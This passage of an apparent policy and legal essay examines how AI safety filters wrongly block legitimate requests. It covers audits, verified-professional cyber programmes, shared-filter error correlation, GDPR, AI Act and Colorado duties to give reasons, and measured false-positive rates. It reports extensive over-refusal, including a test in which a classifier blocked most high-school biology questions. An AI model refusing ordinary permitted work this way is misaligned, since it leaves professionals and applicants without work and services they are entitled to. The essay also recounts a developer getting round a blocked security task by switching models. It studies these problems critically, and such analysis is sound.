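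Even if the refusal isn't anyone's speech, a law requiring a company to explain it would compel speech, so the *Zauderer* test could still apply.

### Error rates, audits and researchers

Companies could publish error rates without any of these problems, but a company that measures its own error rate also chooses the sample and decides what counts as an error. An independent auditor could instead send the filter thousands of test questions whose purpose is known, including some written by pharmacists, so nobody would have to judge a prompt without its context. The auditor could also compare error rates between groups of users, since a low average can hide a high rate for some groups.

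The Digital Services Act uses a version of this system, requiring very large platforms and search engines to pay for yearly audits. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or justify not doing so. Researchers can ask a regulator to obtain internal data for studies of systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses.

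These rules will apply to OpenAI because of ChatGPT, but not to a vendor that sells filters to hospital software firms, because such a vendor runs no platform or search engine, however many hospitals it serves. An auditor could examine a large deployer's filter from the outside but might have no right to the vendor's training data. An annual audit could also easily describe a filter that no longer exists. Anthropic, for example, changed Fable 5's safeguards in June, July and August 2026.

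### Rephrasing and switching

Choice of service can work within minutes. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude to look for security flaws in a product they were building. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work. The developer switched to GLM 5.3, a published model that anyone can run, and used it to confirm and fix the flaw faster than any appeals process would have allowed.

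But the developer knew that a safeguard was responsible, and therefore that another model might help. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces a message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that names the type of restriction and links to a form for requesting an adjustment. A pharmacist who sees "Something went wrong" isn't told that a safeguard was responsible. Anyone who relies on choice to protect users should therefore want companies to disclose blocks, even if they oppose a right to reasons.

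### Programmes for verified professionals

The form in that message leads to another substitute for individual rights, in which a company checks who a user is and then relaxes its filter for that user's future work, so nobody has to argue about each block. The two largest programmes cover cybersecurity, where the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Both belong to model providers that run their own classifiers.

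Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced security assessments.

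| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give registration details | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | As above, plus evidence of security testing work | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | None |
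| OpenAI, Blue | Adults on eligible paid plans, and organisations | Government ID for individuals; a business check for organisations | None given in its overview |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Business check and a separate eligibility decision | None given in its overview |

Applicants also have to secure their accounts. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of the keys that software uses to reach its models, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026. It keeps members' data to watch for misuse unless they already have an exemption. OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a physical security key. OpenAI's identity check also includes signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organisations, the verification company Persona runs a business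 check before OpenAI makes its own assessment, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Approval can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic's programme approved the same afternoon. But both companies warn members to expect some refusals of legitimate work even after approval. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher generally has no way to get fewer refusals on those models.

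People who reach a model through another company's product are worse off. OpenAI doesn't let members extend their access to customers. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. It lets users of some outside platforms apply, but only if the platform supports the programme. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer using Claude through the coding tool Cursor reports that Anthropic referred the request back to Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

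Anthropic's programme would not help the pharmacist, because it leaves the company's safeguards on biology and other subjects in place. A similar scheme for clinicians might work well, since the hospital already knows who its pharmacists are. But the filter's operator would have to trust the hospital's confirmation or check each licence itself.

These programmes also create a new decision that people may want to contest. When OpenAI turns an applicant down, its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI's earlier guidance ruled out retries and appeals, but the current version allows another attempt if the system offers one. Anthropic has published general grounds for refusing organisations, such as non-defensive work or military customers, and lets applicants try again after seven days.

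OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to apply again. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a user who lost access on 19 August saw only a message that the account was ineligible or that OpenAI couldn't verify the user's identity. A decision to remove access, like an account flag, concerns a person and can affect months of work, so the lenders' duties fit it better than they fit a blocked prompt.

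### When every product makes the same mistake

The developer who switched to GLM could choose a tool, but the pharmacist can't, because the hospital bought the assistant and may forbid staff to enter patient details anywhere else. Most people who use AI at work are in the same position. Even someone who can switch may find that the next product uses the same filter, as would a customer who left UiPath for another firm that also relies on Microsoft's classifier.

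When several products use the same filter, they share its mistakes. Researchers call this problem *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Suppose three products each block 5% of legitimate requests. If their filters make mistakes independently, the chance that all three block a given legitimate request is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If all three use one vendor's filter at the same threshold, the chance is 5%.

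| Per million legitimate requests | Three independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one product blocks the request | 142,625 | 50,000 |
| All three products block it | 125 | 50,000 |
| Total blocks across the three products | 150,000 | 150,000 |

An auditor who tested the products one at a time would report the same 5% error rate in both columns. With independent filters, more requests are blocked at least once, but almost all of those get through on another product. With a shared filter, all three products block the same 50,000 requests. Products that share only part of their screening are not much safer. If a common filter caused three of the five percentage points and each product's own filter caused the rest independently, all three products would still block just over 30,000 of the same requests.

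*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes a way to measure this. It divides the actual rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. In the example, that is 50,000 divided by 125, or 400. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Two vendors that trained their filters on the same collection of harmful prompts might therefore share mistakes even though neither uses the other's product.

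Toups and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found inputs that every available system got wrong, and improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of these shared failures. These studies did not examine safety filters, so they don't measure how often a blocked user would be blocked everywhere. But given their results, it is unsafe to assume that different vendors' errors are independent. Any filter that lacks the context is likely to flag a question about a lethal dose.

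Shared filters weaken the case for choice but strengthen the case for audits. If one vendor serves a thousand products, an auditor who finds a fault in its filter can help the users of all of them, and the vendor may need to fix it only once. But auditors would have to test the vendor directly, and count the requests that fail in many products as well as measure each product's average failure rate.

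In the pharmacist's case, the hospital is the only customer that could switch to another assistant. To choose well, it would need to know how often the filter blocks its staff, how rival assistants handle clinical questions, and which vendor supplies each rival's filter. If it didn't know the vendors, it could pay to replace the assistant and end up with the same filter.

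## Who owes the user reasons under present law

Whether blocked users need new rights depends partly on what companies already have to tell them. If privacy and consumer law require companies to explain a block that does serious harm, rules copied from lending or social media would add little.

Much of the law turns on what the user has lost, so two more invented cases are useful alongside the pharmacist's.

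- A *benefits applicant* has to apply for housing benefit through her city's AI assistant. She writes that she left home because her partner threatened to kill her. An outside classifier blocks the text as violent content, her application never reaches a caseworker, and she misses the deadline.
- A *freelancer* edits virology papers with a writing tool built on another company's model. The model provider's classifier flags her identifier for suspicious biological activity. The tool stops working for her, and she loses a client.

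### Automated decisions about people

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. The pharmacist's question names nobody, but if the assistant's log links it to a login, it is personal data for the hospital. It may not be personal data for a vendor that receives only the text. In a 2025 judgment arising from the failure of a Spanish bank, the CJEU held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The benefits applicant's form is clearly personal data. The freelancer's identifier probably is too, because the model provider uses it to single her out, even if it doesn't know her name.

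Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the GDPR offers an effective right to explanation, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside Article 22. Filters meet the condition more easily than most systems because nobody reads the pharmacist's question before the software blocks it. After the SCHUFA ruling, even the vendor's score might count as the decision if it determines the outcome.

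In the applicant's case, the filter had already determined the result, because the caseworker saw only an empty form. The city could argue that the caseworker nonetheless made the decision by closing an incomplete file.

Article 22 doesn't apply to the freelancer's case if a trained employee of the model provider read her conversations and could have rejected the flag, but she can't see whether that happened. An employee who approves whatever the system flags doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this view in 2023, when it found that Uber's staff had little more than symbolic involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and ordered the company to explain its decisions.

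### Whether the effect is significant

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the applicant has a strong case. The city might reply that the filter only blocked a text and that the missed deadline cost her the benefit. That would be a weak defence if the assistant was the only way to apply.

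According to the guidelines, an effect can be similarly significant if it seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes or discriminates against them. The freelancer probably qualifies, because she has lost her income from a client and the flag may be permanent. The Uber drivers' loss of work was similar.

The pharmacist probably doesn't qualify under Article 22, because they can quickly get the answer by rephrasing the question or opening a reference book. The serious risk is to the patient, but Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, and the filter made no decision about the patient. Most single blocks also fail the test because they are brief, leave the user other ways to get the answer, and don't change the user's legal position.

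In a few cases, a single block might qualify, such as one that stops a student's answer in a timed exam or cuts someone off from a health service's only channel for urgent appointments. A series of small blocks might also qualify if it kept one group of people from using a service, for example because the filter often misread their dialect. The amount of money involved is not decisive, as Dun & Bradstreet showed.

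A decision that meets the test can still be lawful. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) explains that if the decision rests on the person's consent or a contract, they can demand human intervention and contest the result. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. If a national law authorises the city's system, that law must include its own safeguards, so the applicant's rights could differ between countries.

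### The company that has to answer

The GDPR distinguishes *controllers*, which decide why and how to process personal data, from *processors*, which process it on a controller's behalf. People exercise their rights against the controller. In the pharmacist's case, the controller is probably the hospital, with the software firm as its processor and the vendor as a further processor under the firm. The pharmacist would therefore have to turn to the hospital, which knows the least of the three about the block.

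The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring processors to help controllers answer requests, as far as possible. The hospital can ask the software firm, which can ask the vendor. But the vendor can truthfully reply that it has nothing to send if it has deleted the text or if its classifier doesn't produce reasons.

The roles change when a company uses data for its own purposes. A model provider that blocks an identifier to enforce its own policy on biological weapons is probably the controller for that flag, even if it is only a processor for the rest of the writing tool's traffic. This helps the freelancer, because the company that knows the grounds also owes her the explanation. But a controller that can't tell which data belong to a person may refuse access until she provides information that identifies her. She would need the writing tool's maker to confirm which identifier is hers.

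### What a user can ask for

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data a controller holds about them and, under paragraph (1)(h), get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and those decisions' expected consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats Article 15(1)(h), Article 22 and recital 71 as the GDPR's answer to whether a right to explanation exists. After Dun & Bradstreet, the applicant and the freelancer could expect to learn which procedure and principles the company actually applied to them, except any trade secrets a regulator or court let it withhold.

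Article 15(1)(h) is compulsory only for decisions covered by Article 22, so it probably doesn't help the pharmacist. The rest of Article 15 applies however trivial the block was. The pharmacist can ask the hospital for a copy of the logged question and anything stored with it. If the log contains the label "self-harm, high", the hospital should include it, because it is information about the pharmacist's question. Disclosing the label would amount to giving a category reason for the block.

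The pharmacist could also learn who made the filter. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people can normally demand the names of the organisations that received their data, not just a general description of them. A vendor counts as a recipient even when it works on the hospital's behalf.

These rights have practical limits. The hospital has a month to reply, or up to three for complicated requests. If nobody kept the text or the label, it will have nothing to provide. The pharmacist also has to know to ask, because Article 15 doesn't require anyone to tell users about a block when it happens.

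The modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, is more generous. It entitles people to know the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, whether or not a human was also involved. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes its broader wording. But a treaty binds states, so the pharmacist would need a national law that put the right into effect.

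### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so the city couldn't refuse to explain on the ground that a caseworker was involved. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

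The *deployer* must give the explanation. In the AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. For the pharmacist, that would be the hospital, and the software firm would be the system's *provider*.

Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Safety filters for chatbots are not on the list. The European Commission decided in May 2026 that the list needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

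The pharmacist's assistant only supplies drug information, so it appears to fall outside Annex III. The annex does not cover the freelancer's case either. It includes systems that companies use to manage workers or end their contracts, but the model provider is not her client and did not build its classifier for that purpose. That would change if a freelance marketplace used safety flags to decide whom to remove.

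The benefits applicant has the best claim, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The city could still object that the filter, not the eligibility system, stopped her application, and that Annex III doesn't list content filters. That objection would be weaker if the supplier had sold the assistant and the filter as one system. Her right to an explanation might therefore depend on whether the city bought the two together or separately.

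### What the two omnibus laws change

The EU has been revising both laws through "omnibus" legislation, which amends several laws at once. The omnibus on AI has passed, while the one on data protection is still a proposal.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It does not amend or postpone Article 86, which therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. But it does postpone Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, so Article 86 may have no systems to apply to until December 2027.

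The applicant could have to wait much longer. The regulation generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

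Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs to comply with the Act. Under the omnibus, breaching this duty can also lead to a fine. From December 2027, the company that built the city's assistant should therefore be able to press the filter's vendor for technical information. However, the vendor's duty is meant to help the provider meet its own obligations, and Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the city.

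The regulation also gives companies a new reason to filter. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to market AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The preamble includes prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards, but does not add any duty to notify users when these block a legitimate request.

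The data protection omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and has added an amendment on coded data. A narrower definition would make it easier for a model provider to argue that the freelancer's identifier isn't personal data.

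Two other changes in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 could affect blocked users. One would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The other would make it easier to refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, and a company might refuse on this ground when a user mainly wants to know why a filter blocked their request. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

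### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a user depends largely on state law outside fields such as credit. Colorado's new statute is close to the lending model. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision" about someone's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The deployer must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct false data and ask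 for a human review. The General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, presents the review as a right, but the Act requires it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The pharmacist falls outside the Act for several reasons. Refusing to answer a question about a dose isn't a decision about the pharmacist's access to anything on the Act's list. The Act excludes content moderation, which might well include safety filtering. It also exempts hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, and the companies that serve them, except in employment decisions.

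The freelancer is probably excluded too, because the employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. She may lose more from an account flag than many job applicants lose from a rejection, but the Act treats the flag as her own business problem.

The Act could help the benefits applicant, because public benefits are on the list and losing access to them is an adverse outcome. The city might argue that its filter was doing content moderation, which the Act does not define. It might also argue that a public body is not a "person doing business in Colorado", which is how the Act defines a deployer. A private contractor running the assistant would have a harder time making the second argument.

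A deployer may not have the information it needs, so the Act requires developers to give deployers whatever is reasonably necessary for their notices and to tell them if anything is withheld. The deployer has to pass on details about the system and its inputs only to the extent that the developer supplied them. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it intended or marketed the component for such a system, and not if someone built the component in without the maker's knowledge. The vendor of a general-purpose filter could easily fall outside that definition.

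Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the applicant can't sue under it herself. If the company could fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue.

Many details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asks the public when human review is commercially reasonable, whether it should have a deadline, and how to decide whether a component belongs to a covered system. The answer to the last question could determine whether filter vendors have to provide any information.

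The same document covers Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which deals with filters more directly. Operators of public chatbots must have a procedure for prompts about suicide or self-harm, and must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. The attorney general can also require figures on the reliability of their safeguards. If those figures included false positives, the public would learn how often chatbots mistake ordinary questions for signs of suicide risk. The department's description of the Act mentions no right to reasons for the people who asked those questions, and the Act wouldn't cover the pharmacist's assistant, which isn't open to the public.

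### Consumer law

Consumer law treats a block as a possible defect in something the user paid for. In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a service to match its description and to have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, including functionality and continuity. If it doesn't, the seller must fix it. If that fails, the consumer can get a price reduction or, for a defect that isn't minor, end the contract.

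A consumer who pays for a chatbot would struggle to argue that one blocked question is a defect, because people expect such products to have filters. The case would be stronger if the filter frequently blocked ordinary questions, or if the seller advertised one model and regularly fell back to a weaker one. A seller can lower the standard that consumers may expect only if they specifically agree to the difference, so a vague sentence about safety measures in the terms may not be enough. The seller is responsible even when a vendor's filter is at fault, but it can try to recover its losses from the vendor.

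The directive doesn't require the seller to explain the defect. It also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, unless a country has extended it to others, so it generally excludes the pharmacist and the freelancer. The benefits applicant is claiming a public entitlement rather than buying a service.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Companies therefore face more legal risk from silent blocks than from visible ones. A company that secretly weakens an answer while presenting it as the best model's work has arguably deceived the user, but it could fix this by notifying users, without giving reasons.

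A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The freelancer's case fits this test better than the pharmacist's. She lost income, and she could hardly avoid a rule that nobody had explained to her. The provider would argue that blocking suspicious biological activity protects the public and that explaining its flags would weaken that protection. The FTC would have to weigh that benefit against her injury.

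The FTC has shown interest in unexplained restrictions. In February 2025 it asked the public about technology platforms that deny or degrade people's access because of what they say or whom they associate with. It was concerned about confusing or unpredictable procedures that cut users off, sometimes without an appeal, and asked whether they broke the law. The inquiry suggests the agency thought existing law might cover these practices. But it was a request for comments, prompted mainly by complaints of political censorship, and it created no duty to give reasons. Individuals can't sue under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, although many states have similar laws that let them.

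### What the contracts leave to the deployer

Where legislation requires little, the companies' own terms decide who deals with the user. They mostly leave this to the deployer.

Microsoft's and Google Cloud's standard data protection terms treat the business customer as the controller. When a member of the public asks either company for data it handles for a customer, the company refers that person to the customer. This follows the GDPR's division of roles, but it means that a pharmacist who manages to learn the vendor's name and writes to it will probably be referred to the vendor's customer.

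Under the filters' documentation, a deployer also may show users the category and give them a way to report mistakes, but doesn't have to do either. A software firm can comply with all of this and show its users only the message "Something went wrong".

Account flags are an exception, because the provider controls the decision but the deployer has to deal with the person affected. The maker of the freelancer's writing tool can see that the provider has blocked her identifier, but it can't remove the block. If it gave her a new identifier, it would be helping her evade the provider's safeguard and might endanger its own access.

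A hospital or city could negotiate better terms that require its software supplier to tell users about every block, pass on the category, keep blocked text for a fixed period and answer complaints within a day. The supplier would then need matching promises from the filter's vendor. Large buyers may get them, but a small firm renting a standard filter from Microsoft probably has to accept the product as it is.

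### Duties and knowledge compared

The table shows the legal position in the EU in December 2026, assuming that the pharmacist's and applicant's filters came from separate vendors and that the model provider is the controller for the freelancer's flag.

| Step | Who knows | Who controls it | Who owes it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The deployer, which receives the signal | The deployer, which writes the message | Nobody clearly owes the pharmacist notice of the block. The city and the model provider must disclose that they make significant automated decisions, but not necessarily each block |
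| Category reason | The vendor or model provider, and often the deployer | The deployer for blocks, the model provider for flags | The hospital, city or model provider, on request, if it holds the category with the user's data |
| Specific reason | Often nobody, unless the classifier can produce one | The vendor, or the model provider for flags | Nobody owes the pharmacist one. The city and the model provider probably owe an explanation under the GDPR |
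| Review | The user knows the purpose; the companies may have the text | The deployer for blocks, the model provider for flags | Nobody owes the pharmacist a review. The city owes what national law provides, and the model provider probably owes human intervention |
| Remedy | The user knows what was lost | The deployer for thresholds, the vendor for the classifier, the model provider for flags | Nobody owes the pharmacist an answer. The other two can contest the decision, but may not win |

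The organization that owes the user a specific reason often can't produce one. Suppose the benefits applicant asks the city why the assistant rejected her text. The city has a record that reads "violence, medium". When it asks for more, the vendor replies that its classifier scores whole passages and doesn't record which words mattered. The city can tell her that a filter flagged her application as violent, but not that the sentence about her partner's threat triggered the flag, or that the application would have gone through without it.

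In Colorado, everyone involved could leave the user without reasons and still comply with the law. The city would have passed on all the information it received. The vendor would owe the city nothing if it had sold an ordinary content filter without knowing that the city would use it for benefits.

The city could still get an approximate reason by running altered versions of her text through the filter, if it had kept the text and the vendor hadn't changed the classifier since. The maker of the freelancer's writing tool can't do this for an account flag because it doesn't know which of her requests the provider counted against her.

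Lawmakers could instead copy US credit law and make the deployer's duty unconditional, so that a city could use a filter only if it could explain the filter's decisions. Vendors that wanted the city's business would then have to supply reasons. This might work for large public buyers, but smaller deployers would have to choose between breaking the law and giving up a filter they need. Their users can rely on getting an explanation only if the vendor must also supply the reason, or at least the means of finding it. The deployer would still have to give the reason to the applicant, because the vendor doesn't know who the applicant is.

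## How often classifiers block legitimate requests, and whose

A vendor that can't say why it blocked a request does little harm if its classifier is almost never wrong and its mistakes are spread evenly across users. Each user would lose a few minutes a year, and audits could deal with the errors. Individual rights to explanation matter more if mistakes are common or keep affecting the same people.

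Published figures are hard to compare because companies report different measures. The *block rate* is the share of all requests that a classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Neither gives the share of blocks that are mistakes, which is what a blocked user would want to know.

### A million requests

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones (0.005 × 999,900). Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful, even though the classifier classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly.

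In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harmful requests are this rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. If *f* is cut to 0.05%, about 500 wrongful blocks remain and 16% of blocks are correct. For half of all blocks to be correct, the classifier could block only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

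The share of blocks that are mistaken also depends on who uses the product. If 1% of requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the original classifier's blocks would be correct. In the pharmacist's hospital, where hardly anyone is planning a poisoning, nearly every block would be a mistake. A customer can therefore learn little about its own share of mistaken blocks from a vendor's average across all customers.

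The filter may still be a good idea, since one of the 95 harmful requests might have led to a death. But a company can't presume that a blocked user intended harm. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 50 legitimate requests a day would be blocked about once every four days.

When requests pass through more than one filter, the share of legitimate requests blocked depends on how the filters are connected. In the table, the filters' errors are assumed to be independent.

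| Per million requests, 100 of them harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, 0.5% false positives | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| One filter, 0.05% false positives | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Two 0.5% filters, either of which can block | 99.8 | 9,974 | 1.0% |
| Two 0.5% filters, which must both flag the request | 90.3 | 25 | 78% |

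When either filter can block a request, the second one stops about five more harmful requests and nearly 5,000 more legitimate ones. Filters run by separate companies usually work this way. Three of them would together wrongly block almost 15,000 requests, though each company could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Requiring two filters to agree before refusing a request works much better for honest users, but the gain would be smaller than in the table because real filters often make the same mistakes. Anthropic built something similar into its own classifiers. A first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange. Anthropic explains that this stage can tolerate more false positives because it passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage instead of refusing them. According to United Nations University, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges and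 the system ends up refusing 0.05%, so more than 99% of flagged exchanges go through. A single company can design its filters this way, but separate companies would have to share their scores to do the same.

### What the companies' figures measure

United Nations University calls that 0.05% a false-positive rate, but *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that describes the system, reports it as the refusal rate on real traffic, which includes any justified refusals. The figure still gives an upper limit on wrongful refusals, because if the system refuses 500 exchanges in a million, it can't have wrongly refused more than 500.

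The same caution applies to the system's predecessor. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the earlier classifiers did not increase refusals on its chat service by a statistically significant amount. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts their refusal rate at 0.38%, which still means 3,800 refusals per million requests, and counts that rate among the reasons they were hard to deploy.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. If each session had 20 requests and blocks fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Neither figure measures how many of the blocks were wrong.

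Later announcements reported reductions without giving the original rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, describes the same improvement in its cybersecurity safeguards as 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in another. These would be equivalent only if wrongful and justified interventions had fallen in proportion. Part of the drop also came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which meant that a request correctly blocked in August could be legitimate in September.

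The 85% reduction that Anthropic reported for biology in August similarly changed meaning. It first covered all biology-related switches to a weaker model, but by September it referred to how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Without the original rate, a reader can't tell whether one in a hundred such questions still triggers a switch or one in ten.

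In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". This is narrower than what most users would call a mistake. Anthropic intends to block some professional toxicology questions, so those blocks would not count as false positives even when the questions are entirely proper. It is also unclear whether the definition covers probably harmless requests that are blocked deliberately as a safety margin. In June, Anthropic had called such blocks false positives.

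To measure how often legitimate cybersecurity requests are blocked, Anthropic took real sessions from two older models and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. It then checked how many of these the new classifier would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, though Anthropic shows the rates only in charts. Using real traffic is a strength of this method, but the language model that graded the sessions applied Anthropic's own policy and had no more context than the classifier.

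A comparison in the September announcement gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. The gap of about five points isn't a false-positive rate, since some of it may be chance and some tasks may involve skills that Anthropic means to restrict. It could also understate how often the safeguards intervened, because a weaker model took over the affected tasks and may have completed some of them.

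### Tests by outsiders

An outsider can avoid having to judge intent by sending questions known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous and undated test of Anthropic's own classifier, used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects and sent each separately through Claude Code.

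| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with different safeguards, answered all 120. The result fits Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic may have changed the classifier since the test.

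The test is too small to show how the classifier treats other subjects. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate could still be about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 randomly chosen questions with no blocks.

It does show that a low average rate can include a very high rate for some users. Suppose the 5,000 wrongful blocks in the earlier example all fell on 1% of users, who sent 10,000 of the million requests. The overall rate would still be 0.5%, but half of those users' requests would be wrongly blocked. Fable 5 at the time of the test was close to useless for a biology teacher, whatever the rate across all sessions.

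*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked moderation over time using 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social and political topics. Every two weeks, the study's system submitted the texts to OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that developers can call separately, and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

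Encyclopedia articles are among the most neutral texts on these topics, so most of these refusals look unwarranted. But the rates for everyday requests are probably lower, because few people ask a chatbot to repeat Wikipedia articles and the researchers deliberately chose contentious topics. Some refusals also reflect policy rather than error. For example, DeepSeek often refused topics that are politically sensitive in China, as the researchers expected.

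The repeated tests also caught unannounced changes that a yearly audit could have missed. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time but don't show that these caused the changes.

### Filters that disagree

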